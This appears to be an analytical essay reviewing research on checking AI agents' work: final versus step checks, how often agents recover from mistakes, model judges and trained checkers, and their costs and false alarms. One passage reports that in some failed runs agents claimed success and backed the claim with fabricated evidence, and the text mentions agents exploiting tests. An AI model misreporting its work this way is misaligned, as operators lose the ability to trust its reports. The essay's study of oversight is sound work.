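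Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators have to read the logs because nobody can design a test that anticipates every exploit. This is a strong objection to checking only the result, but it gives little reason not to wait until the end, because someone can read a log after the run is over. The objection also applies more strongly to evaluators, who can read a sample of logs to find out whether a benchmark works, than to a developer deciding whether to accept a single bug fix.

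Waiting until the end to check does hurt when later work depends on earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta also gave ten agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents completed 51% of the chains when nobody told them about failures. This rose to 59% when they received a message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair it. Starting a fresh conversation without the message did not help, so the benefit came from learning the hidden tests' verdict, which the agents could not have worked out themselves. As with Cursor's commits, each check was a final check on one request and a step check on the whole chain.

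Building a better check takes a lot of work, as it did for the C compiler, and doesn't always succeed. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems before OpenAI chose 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified, but dozens of the 500 were still faulty. For some work, such as a research report, there may be no quick test to improve.

An operator can find out how bad the existing check is by having people carefully review accepted results. If they review 200 and find 12 faulty ones, the faulty share is about 6%, which can be calculated without knowing p or m. Rejected results are worth reviewing too. Anthropic advises that when a capable model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task or its grader is usually at fault.

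## Whether agents recover from their own mistakes

Premise 2 is that agents usually repair their own mistakes, as the login agent did after two tests failed. This matters mainly because repeating each failed run costs money. How often agents recover depends heavily on the kind of work. They usually recover when fixing code, but usually don't when carrying out other tasks in a terminal or on a desktop.

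### Labelling the first mistake

The most detailed evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, who analysed 2,518 trajectories and released 1,423 of them in a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The full set consists of 1,851 runs on Terminal-Bench, 565 on SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 on a benchmark of biological data analysis. Terminal-Bench tasks take place in a Linux terminal and range from system administration to data science. Five models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, produced the coding and terminal runs.

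Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions:

- The agent committed itself to a decision or changed something, and did not merely read a file or a page.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, not just in hindsight.
- It took the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The two annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it occurred in, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A third person settled disagreements.

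A run counted as recovered if the agent made a mistake and still solved the task. Returning to sensible steps without solving the task was not enough. A run could count as recovered even if the agent did lasting damage along the way.

Of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake, 30.5% recovered. This average hides a large difference between coding and terminal work.

| | Coding | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
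| Runs with a first mistake | 259 | 829 |
| Share of those runs that recovered | 72% | 19% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Failed runs whose last step looked correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |

The coding agents recovered more often than the terminal agents, even though they noticed their mistakes less often. According to model judges that read their reasoning, the coding agents overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, while the terminal agents usually noticed theirs.

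### Why coding agents recover without noticing

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to environment feedback. If a coding agent makes a bad edit and then runs the tests, it sees a failure, and a passing test later confirms the fix. The agent can do this without realising that its earlier reasoning was wrong. A terminal agent may suspect that something is wrong but have no test to show what the problem is or whether its repair worked.

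When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually after an error message. With nothing visibly broken, they caught it in only about one run in seven. Noticing also made little difference to the outcome. Coding agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed, and terminal agents recovered 18% of the time if they had and 16% if they hadn't. (These rates don't average to the 72% and 19% in the table, so they probably cover a slightly different set of runs.)

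*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when an agent got no feedback about an early mistake. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a code repository. The command failed but printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. It got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work and the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

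Agents also have to understand the feedback they get. In another example, an agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant only that a program for running commands as an administrator was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder the task required, and set everything up somewhere else.

Zhao and colleagues compared 610 successful terminal runs with 1,184 failed ones. Error signals appeared in 74% of the successes and 72% of the failures. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs. In the failed runs, only 37% of agents did so before the point after which they never recovered. The gap partly reflects how the researchers defined that point. It typically came one step after the decisive mistake, so agents had little time to respond, and any response that worked would have turned the run into a success.

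The same pattern appears in *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in which agents must survive in a simulated world. Every agent that faced starvation eventually found food, and every builder whose site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. Weaker agents often just repeated a command until it worked. The agents had more trouble with the later stages of long tasks, when no error message prompted them.

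Earlier research also found that language models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. *The Horizon Gap* cites a comparison in which the more accurate model fixed a smaller share of its errors. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while a model that answered 94% correctly fixed 16.7%. The stronger model may have had harder errors left to fix.

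These comparisons don't prove that feedback causes recovery, because coding and terminal tasks differ in other ways, including difficulty. But two experiments that changed only the feedback support the idea. Zhong and colleagues found that coding agents did worse on ordinary tasks when they could not see the tests, and Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed more chains of requests when they learned that a request had failed. Cursor's agents, which got a badly broken codebase working again, were also writing code, and compilers and tests report many coding errors.

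### What follows a mistake that nobody repairs

Mistakes come in clusters, since a step is much more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. If the rates that Rahman and colleagues measured applied throughout a run, a string of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in coding and 2.4 in terminal work. Some of this increase in errors after a wrong step may come from weak models attempting hard tasks, where errors are common anyway, rather than from one error causing the next. Either way, the formula pᴺ wrongly assumes that errors are independent.

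Later mistakes also differ in type from first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Bad actions, such as invalid commands and repeated attempts, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Many of these actions resulted from an earlier wrong belief, so a step check that looks only for invalid commands would often miss the belief that caused them.

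In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive mistake came at a median of step 7, but the median run lasted 27 steps. Agents in only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after recovery became impossible. In another 24%, they recognised something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong thing, and this accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps and unsuccessful ones 12, so an operator might reasonably limit how long an agent spends on one problem.

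In about 84% of the failed coding and terminal runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct on its own. In 26% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fabricated evidence. These findings are good reasons not to trust an agent's closing message, but they are not evidence against final checks, since all of these runs had failed the benchmarks' own final tests.

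### How the definition of a mistake changes the rate

The figure of 30.5% depends heavily on which runs the researchers collected. Of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake, 829 were terminal runs. With equal numbers of coding and terminal runs, the pooled rate would have been about 45%. A company should therefore look at the rate for its own kind of work.

The recovery rate also depends on the definition of a mistake. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from any path to a solution, which excluded small slips that the agent could easily fix, such as a mistyped command. Including those slips would raise the rate. Taken literally, the definition would rule out recovery, so the annotators must have counted some mistakes that a later step could offset.

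The recovery rate also omits 588 runs, or 43% of all failures, in which the annotators found no single decisive mistake because the run went wrong gradually. Counting these as runs that never recovered would instead lower the rate from 30.5% to about 20%. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on the differences between domains directional, because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

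Other researchers have used different definitions. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,403 errors, including minor ones, in desktop and web tasks, and checked whether the agent corrected each one, even if it never finished the task. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* also included small errors, such as calling a command that doesn't exist. *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to recover, measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, corrected every error in a run.

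| Study | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | Errors in successful coding runs that the agent recovered from | 95.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Successful terminal runs that had recovered from at least one error | 71% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors that the agent put right | 54.8% on desktop tasks, 32.8% on web tasks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Runs with a serious mistake that still solved the task | 30.5% |
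| *ReflectPO* | Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 14.19% |

The two highest rates cover only successful runs, which must have got past any error that mattered. They show that a run can succeed despite errors, but they don't measure how likely an agent is to recover from one. Zhao and colleagues report enough data to estimate that. All 1,184 of their failed runs contained errors. If 71% of their 610 successful runs recovered from an error, then about 433 of the 1,617 runs with errors recovered, or 27%. This is much closer to the 19% that Rahman and colleagues found for terminal tasks. However, the two studies aren't independent, because about 71% of the runs in *Failure as a Process* came from a public collection that Rahman and colleagues also used.

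The results of Duan and colleagues are more favourable to premise 2 and show how quickly agents repair small errors. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. A step checker that interrupted the agent at every error would often do so just before the agent fixed the problem itself.

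But repairing only some errors is usually not enough to finish a task. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error in a run, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none.

### Recovery in newer models

Newer models seem to repair more of their errors. Duan and colleagues studied three models. On desktop tasks where all three made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. Later models still have great difficulty with errors that stay hidden.

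*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on long desktop tasks that span several applications. The researchers restored the computer to its state 0 to 25 steps after the decisive mistake in a failed run, then let the same agent continue without a warning. GPT-5.5 did best, but it completed at most 25.5% of the tasks within three attempts from any one starting point. Claude Opus 4.8 completed at most 7.7%. When it could start afresh, GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the simpler tasks that the researchers had used to build the long ones.

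These errors were hard to see, becoming evident a median of 17 steps after the agent made them and, in 60% of cases, only at the last step. Agents succeeded only 15.6% of the time when they noticed that something was wrong, against 12.2% when they did not notice. Some identified the problem but left the damaged file or record as it was, or repaired only some of the consequences.

The results understate how often agents recover in ordinary work. Every starting point came from a failed run, so the test left out all the mistakes that agents had repaired the first time.

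*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models, including a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-sol, on 129 errors that open-weight models had made in customer service and other tasks. Each model took over just after the error. Many of the errors produced no error message. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line receives confirmation that the change succeeded. A recovery counted as complete only if the agent undid the error, finished the task without causing other damage and, in tasks with a user, told the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely in 16% of its attempts, and no other model did so in more than 3%.

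This test is also hard, because most models were dealing with mistakes they hadn't made, 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix, and nobody knew whether another 57 could be fixed. It is stricter than the test used by Rahman and colleagues, which checked only whether the agent solved the task. In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the final test had left the original error in place.

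An agent's ordinary success rate is a poor guide to how well it recovers from mistakes. In *Recovery-Bench*, which starts agents from the state left by failed runs, GPT-5 did relatively badly on fresh terminal tasks but much better when it had to recover. Hu and colleagues found that Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of tasks from a fresh start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model on 8,577 examples of agents finding and repairing earlier mistakes. The model then noticed 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%. When it took over immediately after a mistake, its success rate rose only from 1.2% to 4.7%, but on fresh tasks the rate rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training the same model on a similar amount of flawless work raised the rate on fresh tasks to only 13.8%. An operator whose agents seldom recover may therefore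 be able to train them to do so instead of adding step checks.

### Whether an outside checker can find the mistake

If agents don't catch their own mistakes, a step checker might do it for them. It would have to find the mistake while the agent could still fix it, and give the agent a warning it could use.

Finding the mistake is hard even in a finished run. Rahman and colleagues gave six large models complete trajectories and asked them to identify the first wrong step. The best model found it in 26.8% of the flawed coding runs and 32.3% of the flawed terminal runs. The models were often close. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the coding runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Getting that close may be good enough for a person looking for a bug, but it is less useful for deciding which command to block. On the biology tasks, where runs averaged only ten steps, the best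 model found the exact step 63.2% of the time.

A checker that works during a run also cannot use the later steps as evidence. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of each run and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. Its yes answers were correct 82% of the time, but even when given the task's requirements, it identified only 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point.

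A warning does not necessarily help either. Dokme and colleagues repeated their test with three kinds of assistance. Across all 12 models, agents corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 attempts without help, in 33 when told that an earlier action was wrong, in 33 when told which action it was, and in 151 when given a repair plan. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception on customer service tasks, where each extra piece of information helped it. For most of the models, a checker that could only identify the bad step would have helped very little.

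In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) deliberately led desktop agents off course. The agents rarely returned to a good state when left to continue, but explicit instructions to restore a particular earlier state raised the success rate more than tenfold.

They also found that when an agent had failed a task, resuming from an earlier point in the run produced more successes than starting again, given the same small number of attempts. Even resuming from a randomly chosen point beat a complete restart. The earlier cost formula assumes that every retry starts from the beginning, so an operator who saves the computer's state at intervals could pay less for each good result than the formula suggests, without adding checks on individual steps.

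Some errors can't be repaired afterwards. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs state by state. In nine, they could establish exactly when repair became impossible, and each time it was at the mistaken action, so only a check before that action could have helped. In 14 others, the agent could still have fixed the error at the end of the run, so a final check would have come early enough.

A checker could also concentrate on errors that the agent is unlikely to repair. Duan and colleagues built a method that uses the agent's five most recent steps to predict whether it will repair an error. The method identified 59–75% of the errors that would go unrepaired, depending on the model that ran the agent. When it predicted that an error would go unrepaired, it was right about 70% of the time. However, the errors had already been identified for the method, and the researchers did not test whether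 stepping in would have helped.

### Judging whole runs

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the six models could tell if a run contained any mistake at all. Their results imply these error rates for three of the judges:

| Judge | Coding: flawed runs missed | Coding: flawless runs flagged | Terminal: flawed runs missed | Terminal: flawless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 2% | 80% |
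| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 48% | 3% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 8% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the flawed coding runs. On terminal tasks, all three models flagged at least half of the flawless runs.

The paper's headline scores make the judges look better than this. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of flawed runs a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best judge scored 88% on terminal runs, but three quarters of those runs were flawed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored about 86%. On coding runs, flagging everything would have scored about 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, at 70%.

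These errors are also a reason to doubt model judges as final checkers. Suppose again that 75% of runs are good. At the coding rates in the table, using GPT-5.5 to decide which work to accept would cut the faulty share of accepted work from 25% to 12%, but it would also reject more than half of the good work. Claude Opus 4.6 would cut the faulty share only to 22%. These estimates are rough, because the judges were looking for any mistake in the run, and many coding runs with a mistake still ended well. But the judges were clearly unreliable even though they read the whole trajectory.

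### A small trained checker

A much smaller model did better after training. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Scout first learned from 1,904 labelled trajectories with written explanations, then practised on the same trajectories with rewards for accurate labels.

The reward had to discourage an easy way of cheating. Most steps are correct, so a checker can label nearly all of them accurately by never finding a fault. Let R₁ be the share of correct steps that the checker labels correct, and R₂ the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. A checker that approves everything has R₁ = 1 and R₂ = 0. Averaging the two would give it a score of 0.5, but multiplying them gives 0. For a run with a mistake, the full reward was

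0.7 × R₁ × R₂ + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if the checker's verdict on the whole run was right and 0 otherwise. For a flawless run, the checker earned the first part only by labelling every step correct.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large models on 258 runs it had not seen in training. It also located them in biology tasks, although it was trained only on coding and terminal runs.

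The researchers then used Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the chosen attempts succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. The gain was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the chosen attempts succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone and 76.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash alone. Scout may have helped more on Terminal-Bench because most of its training data came from terminal tasks.

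Scout did not help any agent recover in these tests. Like a final check, it came in only after the runs had finished, though it could read their steps before picking one. Rahman and colleagues suggest that such a checker could stop an agent as soon as it goes wrong, but they did not try this, and Scout would then have to judge each step without seeing what came next. Choosing among finished runs also means paying for more than one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Scout chose from five attempts per task.

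## What step checks cost in money, time and false alarms

Premise 3 is that step checks take money and time and reject some good work. In the earlier example, a step check cost 5 cents, a hundredth of the cost of the run. In experiments where a language model does the checking, step checks have cost much more and mostly brought small gains. Checks written as ordinary programs cost almost nothing to run.

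### Comparing actions before each step

Zou and colleagues had the language model MiniMax-M2.7 attempt the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Without step checks, it solved 75.5% of them, averaged over three runs of the whole set, and took 46.4 steps per task.

They then put a check before every action. The agent proposed five next actions instead of one. MiniMax-M2.7, now acting as a judge, read the history of the run, scored the five and chose one for the harness to carry out. The agent solved 76.0% of the tasks this way, at 2.32 times the cost.

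The researchers also tried checking less often. In one version, the judge compared actions only at every fifth step. In others, a separate model sorted the steps into phases, and the judge compared actions in only one phase. The phases included exploring the code, fixing it, and closing, when the agent declares the work complete or tidies up before submitting it.

Finally, they trained SWE-Verifier, a model with 4 billion parameters, to decide when a comparison is worthwhile. It scores the agent's first proposed action. If the score meets a threshold, the harness carries out the action at once. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and SWE-Verifier picks one. They trained it on 30,000 actions that GPT-5.6 had graded with access to their results. The agent had to propose alternatives at only 3.4% of steps, or once or twice per run.

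| When the checker compared actions | Tasks solved | Steps per run | Cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.5% | 46.4 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| At every step | 76.0% | 35.9 | 2.32 | 3.05 |
| At every fifth step | 75.0% | 44.2 | 1.39 | 1.85 |
| At fixing steps | 76.2% | 45.3 | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| At closing steps | 76.6% | 47.7 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| When SWE-Verifier gave a low score | 77.2% | 46.4 | 1.09 | 1.41 |

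Costs are multiples of the average cost of a run without checks, and the last column shows cost divided by the share of tasks solved. Every kind of step check raised the cost per solved task.

An operator may still be willing to pay for a few more solved tasks. SWE-Verifier added about 9% of the cost of a run to each task and solved about 1.7 more tasks in every hundred, so each extra solved task cost about as much as five runs. That could be worth paying if a developer would otherwise spend an afternoon on the task. An extra solved task cost about as much as 26 runs with checks at closing steps, and about as much as 250 with checks at every step.

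### Why shorter runs cost more

Checking every step shortened the agent's runs by 23%, presumably because the agent made fewer detours. But each step cost about three times as much, because the agent had to write five actions instead of one and the judge had to read the history of the run before scoring them. In total, a checked run cost 2.32 times as much as an unchecked one, with the agent's work accounting for 1.38 and the judge's for 0.94.

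Zou and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. Suppose that in an unchecked run the agent's reading costs x and its writing costs y. With n proposed actions at every step, and runs shorter by a fraction z, the cost is approximately

(1 − z) × [x(1 + α(n − 1)) + ny + x + βy].

The first two terms in the square brackets cover the agent's reading and writing, and the last two cover the judge's. α is the price of rereading text as a fraction of the normal price, since model providers often discount repeated text. β is the cost of the judge's writing relative to the agent's.

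Zou and colleagues set x = 4y, α = 0.2 and β = 2. With three proposals per step, the brackets come to 14.6y, while an unchecked run costs 5y per step. Runs would have to be 66% shorter for the checks to pay for themselves, or 42% shorter if the judge were free. In the paper's main experiment, checking every step shortened runs by at most 17% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 19% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Shorter runs can also be a bad sign. In another version, the agent was told that a judge would choose among its proposals and that it should make them diverse. With three proposals per step, its runs fell to 30.4 steps, but it solved only 70.2% of the tasks. Zou and colleagues think that having to invent alternatives disrupted how the agent explored and repaired the code.

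### How far to trust the differences

Half a percentage point on 500 tasks is two or three tasks. The unchecked attempts had a spread of ±1.40 points, and every figure in the table for checks at fixed times or phases comes from a single attempt, so these results don't show whether checking closing steps is better than checking every fifth step. The differences in cost are much larger and more reliable.

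The SWE-Verifier result is an average over repeated attempts, with a spread of ±0.87 points, and its range overlaps with the unchecked agent's. Zou and colleagues also chose SWE-Verifier's threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks, which may have inflated the result. Their test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is cleaner, because they neither trained SWE-Verifier on that model's actions nor tuned the threshold for it. In that test, SWE-Verifier raised the share of tasks solved from 72.6% to 74.3%, at 1.13 times the cost. Having DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge its own proposals at every step left the share at 72.7%, at 3.99 times the cost.

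The selective checks cost somewhat more than the table shows, because Zou and colleagues counted SWE-Verifier's own computing cost as zero and left out the cost of the model that sorted steps into phases.

More checking can also make results worse. On the 202 tasks, one version of SWE-Verifier solved 72.3% when it compared actions at 0.47% of steps, but only 67.2% when it compared them at every step. The researchers suggest this is because it was trained on widely differing proposals, while an agent's proposals for a single step are often nearly the same.

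Even a large model can struggle to judge a single step. In one example, an agent had to fix a function that mislabelled some Mercurial repository addresses as Git. A judge that saw only the proposed actions chose an edit that would have accepted nonsense addresses as Git. A judge that also saw the result of each action chose an edit that would have rejected valid GitHub addresses. Only a judge that first wrote a checklist avoided both edits. It chose to retest the two addresses from the bug report, which the agent had tested a few steps earlier. Zou and colleagues consider this the right choice, but an operator might reasonably call it a wasted step.

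Another example suggests that the closing steps may deserve attention. In four runs on the same bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, the agent found the fix, regenerated a file the fix needed, and saw its tests pass. In two of them, it then left that file out of its submission and failed. A check at a closing step could have prevented this, but so could a final check that tested exactly the files the agent was about to submit and sent the work back if they failed.

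All these checks choose between actions and never halt a run. At worst they pick a poorer action, so the experiment measures the cost of step checks by models but not the damage from wrongly blocking an agent.

### Running failed tasks again

Someone who checks only the final output could spend the money for step checks on repeating failed runs instead. Zou and colleagues calculated the best possible result of this approach by running each task three times in full and counting it as solved if any run succeeded. MiniMax-M2.7 solved only 82.2% of tasks by this measure.

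Nearly 18% of the tasks remained unsolved after three runs because the agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If every run had an independent 75.5% chance of success, only 1.5% would remain unsolved. The earlier cost formula, (c + f)/p, is therefore too optimistic, because it assumes that each restart has the same chance of success. An operator who kept restarting the unsolved tasks might pay indefinitely, so there has to be a limit on the number of attempts.

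Repeating runs is still a reasonable use of money when the final check is good. Zou and colleagues count the cost of this method as three times that of a single run, but an operator would repeat only the failures. About 24.5% of tasks would need a second run, and between 17.8% and 24.5% would need a third. Each task would then cost 1.42 to 1.49 times as much as a single run, and each solved task about 1.8 times as much, plus the cost of the final checks. Each extra solved task costs six or seven runs, which is a little more than with SWE-Verifier, but repeating runs solves about four times as many extra tasks.

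That calculation holds only if the final check can recognise a correct fix. When MiniMax-M2.7 itself chose among the three finished runs, it reached 75.9%, hardly better than a single run, at 3.5 times the cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better at this and reached 74.3%, but SWE-Verifier achieved the same for about a quarter of the price. An operator with a weak final check may therefore get more from a few well-chosen step checks than from repeated runs.

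### Waiting for the checker

Step checks also take time. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured the delay in workflows that divide a job into subtasks and pass each model's output to the next. They tested several kinds of model check, such as having a model criticise its own answer or having several models debate it. A single check on one output multiplied the time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. These ratios are high partly because a model with 8 billion parameters did the original work, while some checks used one with 70 billion. A check of the same price would add proportionally less to the cost of an expensive agent's work.

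The more expensive checks were not reliably better. On a benchmark of tool use, the small model scored 65.8% without checks. When a judge model combined several of its answers into a new one, the score fell to 39.7%, apparently because the judge often ignored the required format. When the same judge picked one of the answers instead, the score was 71.4%.

Most checks left most outputs unchanged, so Ro and colleagues let the workflow continue while the checker worked. If the checker then changed an output, the system discarded everything that depended on the old version and went back to that step. This cut the average time to a fully checked result by 48.7% on coding tasks and 21.9% on instruction-following tasks.

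An agent that runs ahead of the checker wastes work when the checker disagrees with the original output. If the checker agrees with probability m, the expected waste is (1 − m) times the cost of the work done while waiting. For example, if the checker agrees 80% of the time and the agent gets four steps ahead at 15 cents each, the expected waste is 12 cents. The agent should wait for the check before an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

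To find out which checks matter most, Ro and colleagues inserted faults at different points in more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last subtask did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later subtasks could often correct them. If there is money for only one check, the researchers put it on the final output. They put a second check on the first subtask, where a misread instruction can affect everything that follows.

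They nevertheless argue that checking only the final output wastes computing power and misses chances to stop errors early. Their system improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% over workflows with no checks, but that comparison doesn't show how much the earlier checks added beyond what a final check alone would achieve.

### Checking at the end or every five steps

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) more directly compared checking an agent's work when it tried to stop with checking it after every five steps. The agents worked on desktop tasks from OSWorld and on tasks from VisualWebArena, which uses shopping, classified-advertisement and discussion sites. At each check, a model judge reviewed the agent's screenshots and actions. If the judge found a fault, it explained what was wrong and the agent continued.

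| Benchmark | No checks | Check when the agent stops | Check every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 21.7% | 24.9% | 26.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 45.0% | 54.0% | 54.9% |

The check at the end provided two thirds of the improvement on OSWorld and about nine tenths on VisualWebArena. Besides accepting or rejecting the work, this check gives the agent an explanation and a chance to repair it. The judge sees the agent's path as well as the result, so these results are evidence about when to check, not about judging the result alone.

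The benefit of frequent checks varied between desktop programs. With the email program Thunderbird, the success rate was 36% with a check at the end and 47% with checks every five steps. With presentation software, frequent checks lowered the success rate from 35% to 29%. These groups contain few tasks, so chance may explain some of the differences. Andrade and colleagues chose frequent checks for OSWorld because the agent could quickly get into a state that was hard to recover from, for example by deleting a file.

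On VisualWebArena, improving the judge raised the success rate by about eight percentage points, while checking more often raised it by about one. The improved judge, which is the one in the table, first described how people normally do such a task, then compared the agent's run with that description. Without the description, the judge approved too much faulty work, and the success rate was 46.1% with a check at the end and 46.9% with checks every five steps.

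A model judge also adds a lot of text processing when it is used at the end of a run. On VisualWebArena, the better judge and the extra work it prompted raised the amount of text processed to 2.2 times that of the unchecked agent. The amount per solved task rose from about 2.2 times the text of one unchecked run to 4.1 times. Premise 3 therefore counts partly against model judges in general, not only against using them during a run.

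### How often a step checker interrupts good work

A checker that is nearly always right about single steps can still interrupt most runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a model judge wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and that its errors are independent. For flawless runs of 46 steps, about the average length in the SWE-Verifier experiment, the judge would interrupt about 91% at least once (1 − 0.95⁴⁶). A single final check with the same false-alarm rate would reject only 5% of flawless runs.

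Suppose also that 3% of steps are wrong, roughly how often Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents make an error after a correct step, and that the judge catches 80% of them. In 1,000 steps, it would flag 24 of the 30 wrong steps and about 49 of the 970 correct ones, so only one alarm in three would be real. A person who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 11 hours to review the alarms from 100 runs.

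For nine out of ten flawless runs to finish without a false alarm, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.23% of correct steps. Real false alarms probably cluster, since a judge that misinterprets a task may repeat the same false alarm many times. Fewer runs would then have false alarms, but an agent in one of those runs might never pass the judge's check.

A false alarm does little harm if the agent can explain itself or double-check its work. On VisualWebArena, the end-of-run judge wrongly rejected the agent's result on 7.4% of all tasks, or about one in six of those the agent had solved. The agent still succeeded on most of them, and only 0.8% of all tasks turned from successes into failures. In one of these failures, a result from either Ohio or Pennsylvania was acceptable, but the judge required the cheapest across both states. The agent ran out of steps trying to get back to the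 Ohio results.

### When warnings derail an agent

Some agents handle interruptions much worse than others. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

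On questions that require facts from several articles, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent running MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5% at best. With the same checker, an agent running GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% in the best of the four versions the researchers tried.

The effect depends on how many failures the interventions rescue and how many successes they ruin. Let p be the agent's success rate without them, r the share of failing tasks that they rescue, and d the share of successful tasks that they ruin. The success rate changes by

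(1 − p)r − pd.

For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, interventions help only if the share of failures they rescue is more than three times the share of successes they ruin. An agent that usually fails has fewer successes to ruin. In a simulation of household tasks, a small model succeeded 10.7% of the time in a trial of 50 tasks. Interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and ruined about 56% of its successes, for a net gain of 4.7 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with warnings.

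Some tasks would have switched between success and failure without any intervention, because agents don't succeed on exactly the same tasks each time. This inflates both r and d, but it can't account for a 25-point drop in the overall success rate.

Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would add only four to eight points. Neither of their interventions told the agent what was wrong, so a checker that offered a good repair plan might do better. They recommend measuring r and d on about 50 tasks before using such a checker on real work. This trial is inexpensive, and an operator could also use it to measure the delay and the cost.

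### Checks that cost almost nothing

The strongest reply to premise 3 is that many useful step checks don't need a model. A script can block a dangerous command or confirm that a file still compiles in far less time than a model takes to read a run's history.

Afoud and Wu's pilot study separated the effects of programmed checks from those of model judges. The programs checked simple things, such as whether an answer was empty, whether a tool had reported an error, and whether the answer to a question beginning with "who" was a person or an organisation. They rejected work 24 times, and in eight of those cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. Model judges accounted for only one such correction. The agent that answered eight of ten questions used only programmed checks and read about 3% more text per run than the plain agent.

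The model judge also raised false alarms. It rejected all five plans it was given, typically because a plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. Rewriting the plans didn't help, because no plan can guarantee what a search will find.

The pilot is too small to settle the matter. The agent with programmed checks also had safeguards against getting stuck in loops, including one that stopped it from repeating an identical action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this safeguard alone might explain why it finished when the plain agent did not.

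They suggest using a model judge mainly during development. In their study, the judge detected that the agent had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, a mistake that all seven programmed answer checks had missed. They could then catch the same mistake with three lines of code. An operator who keeps turning the judge's discoveries into code checks pays for each discovery once instead of on every run.

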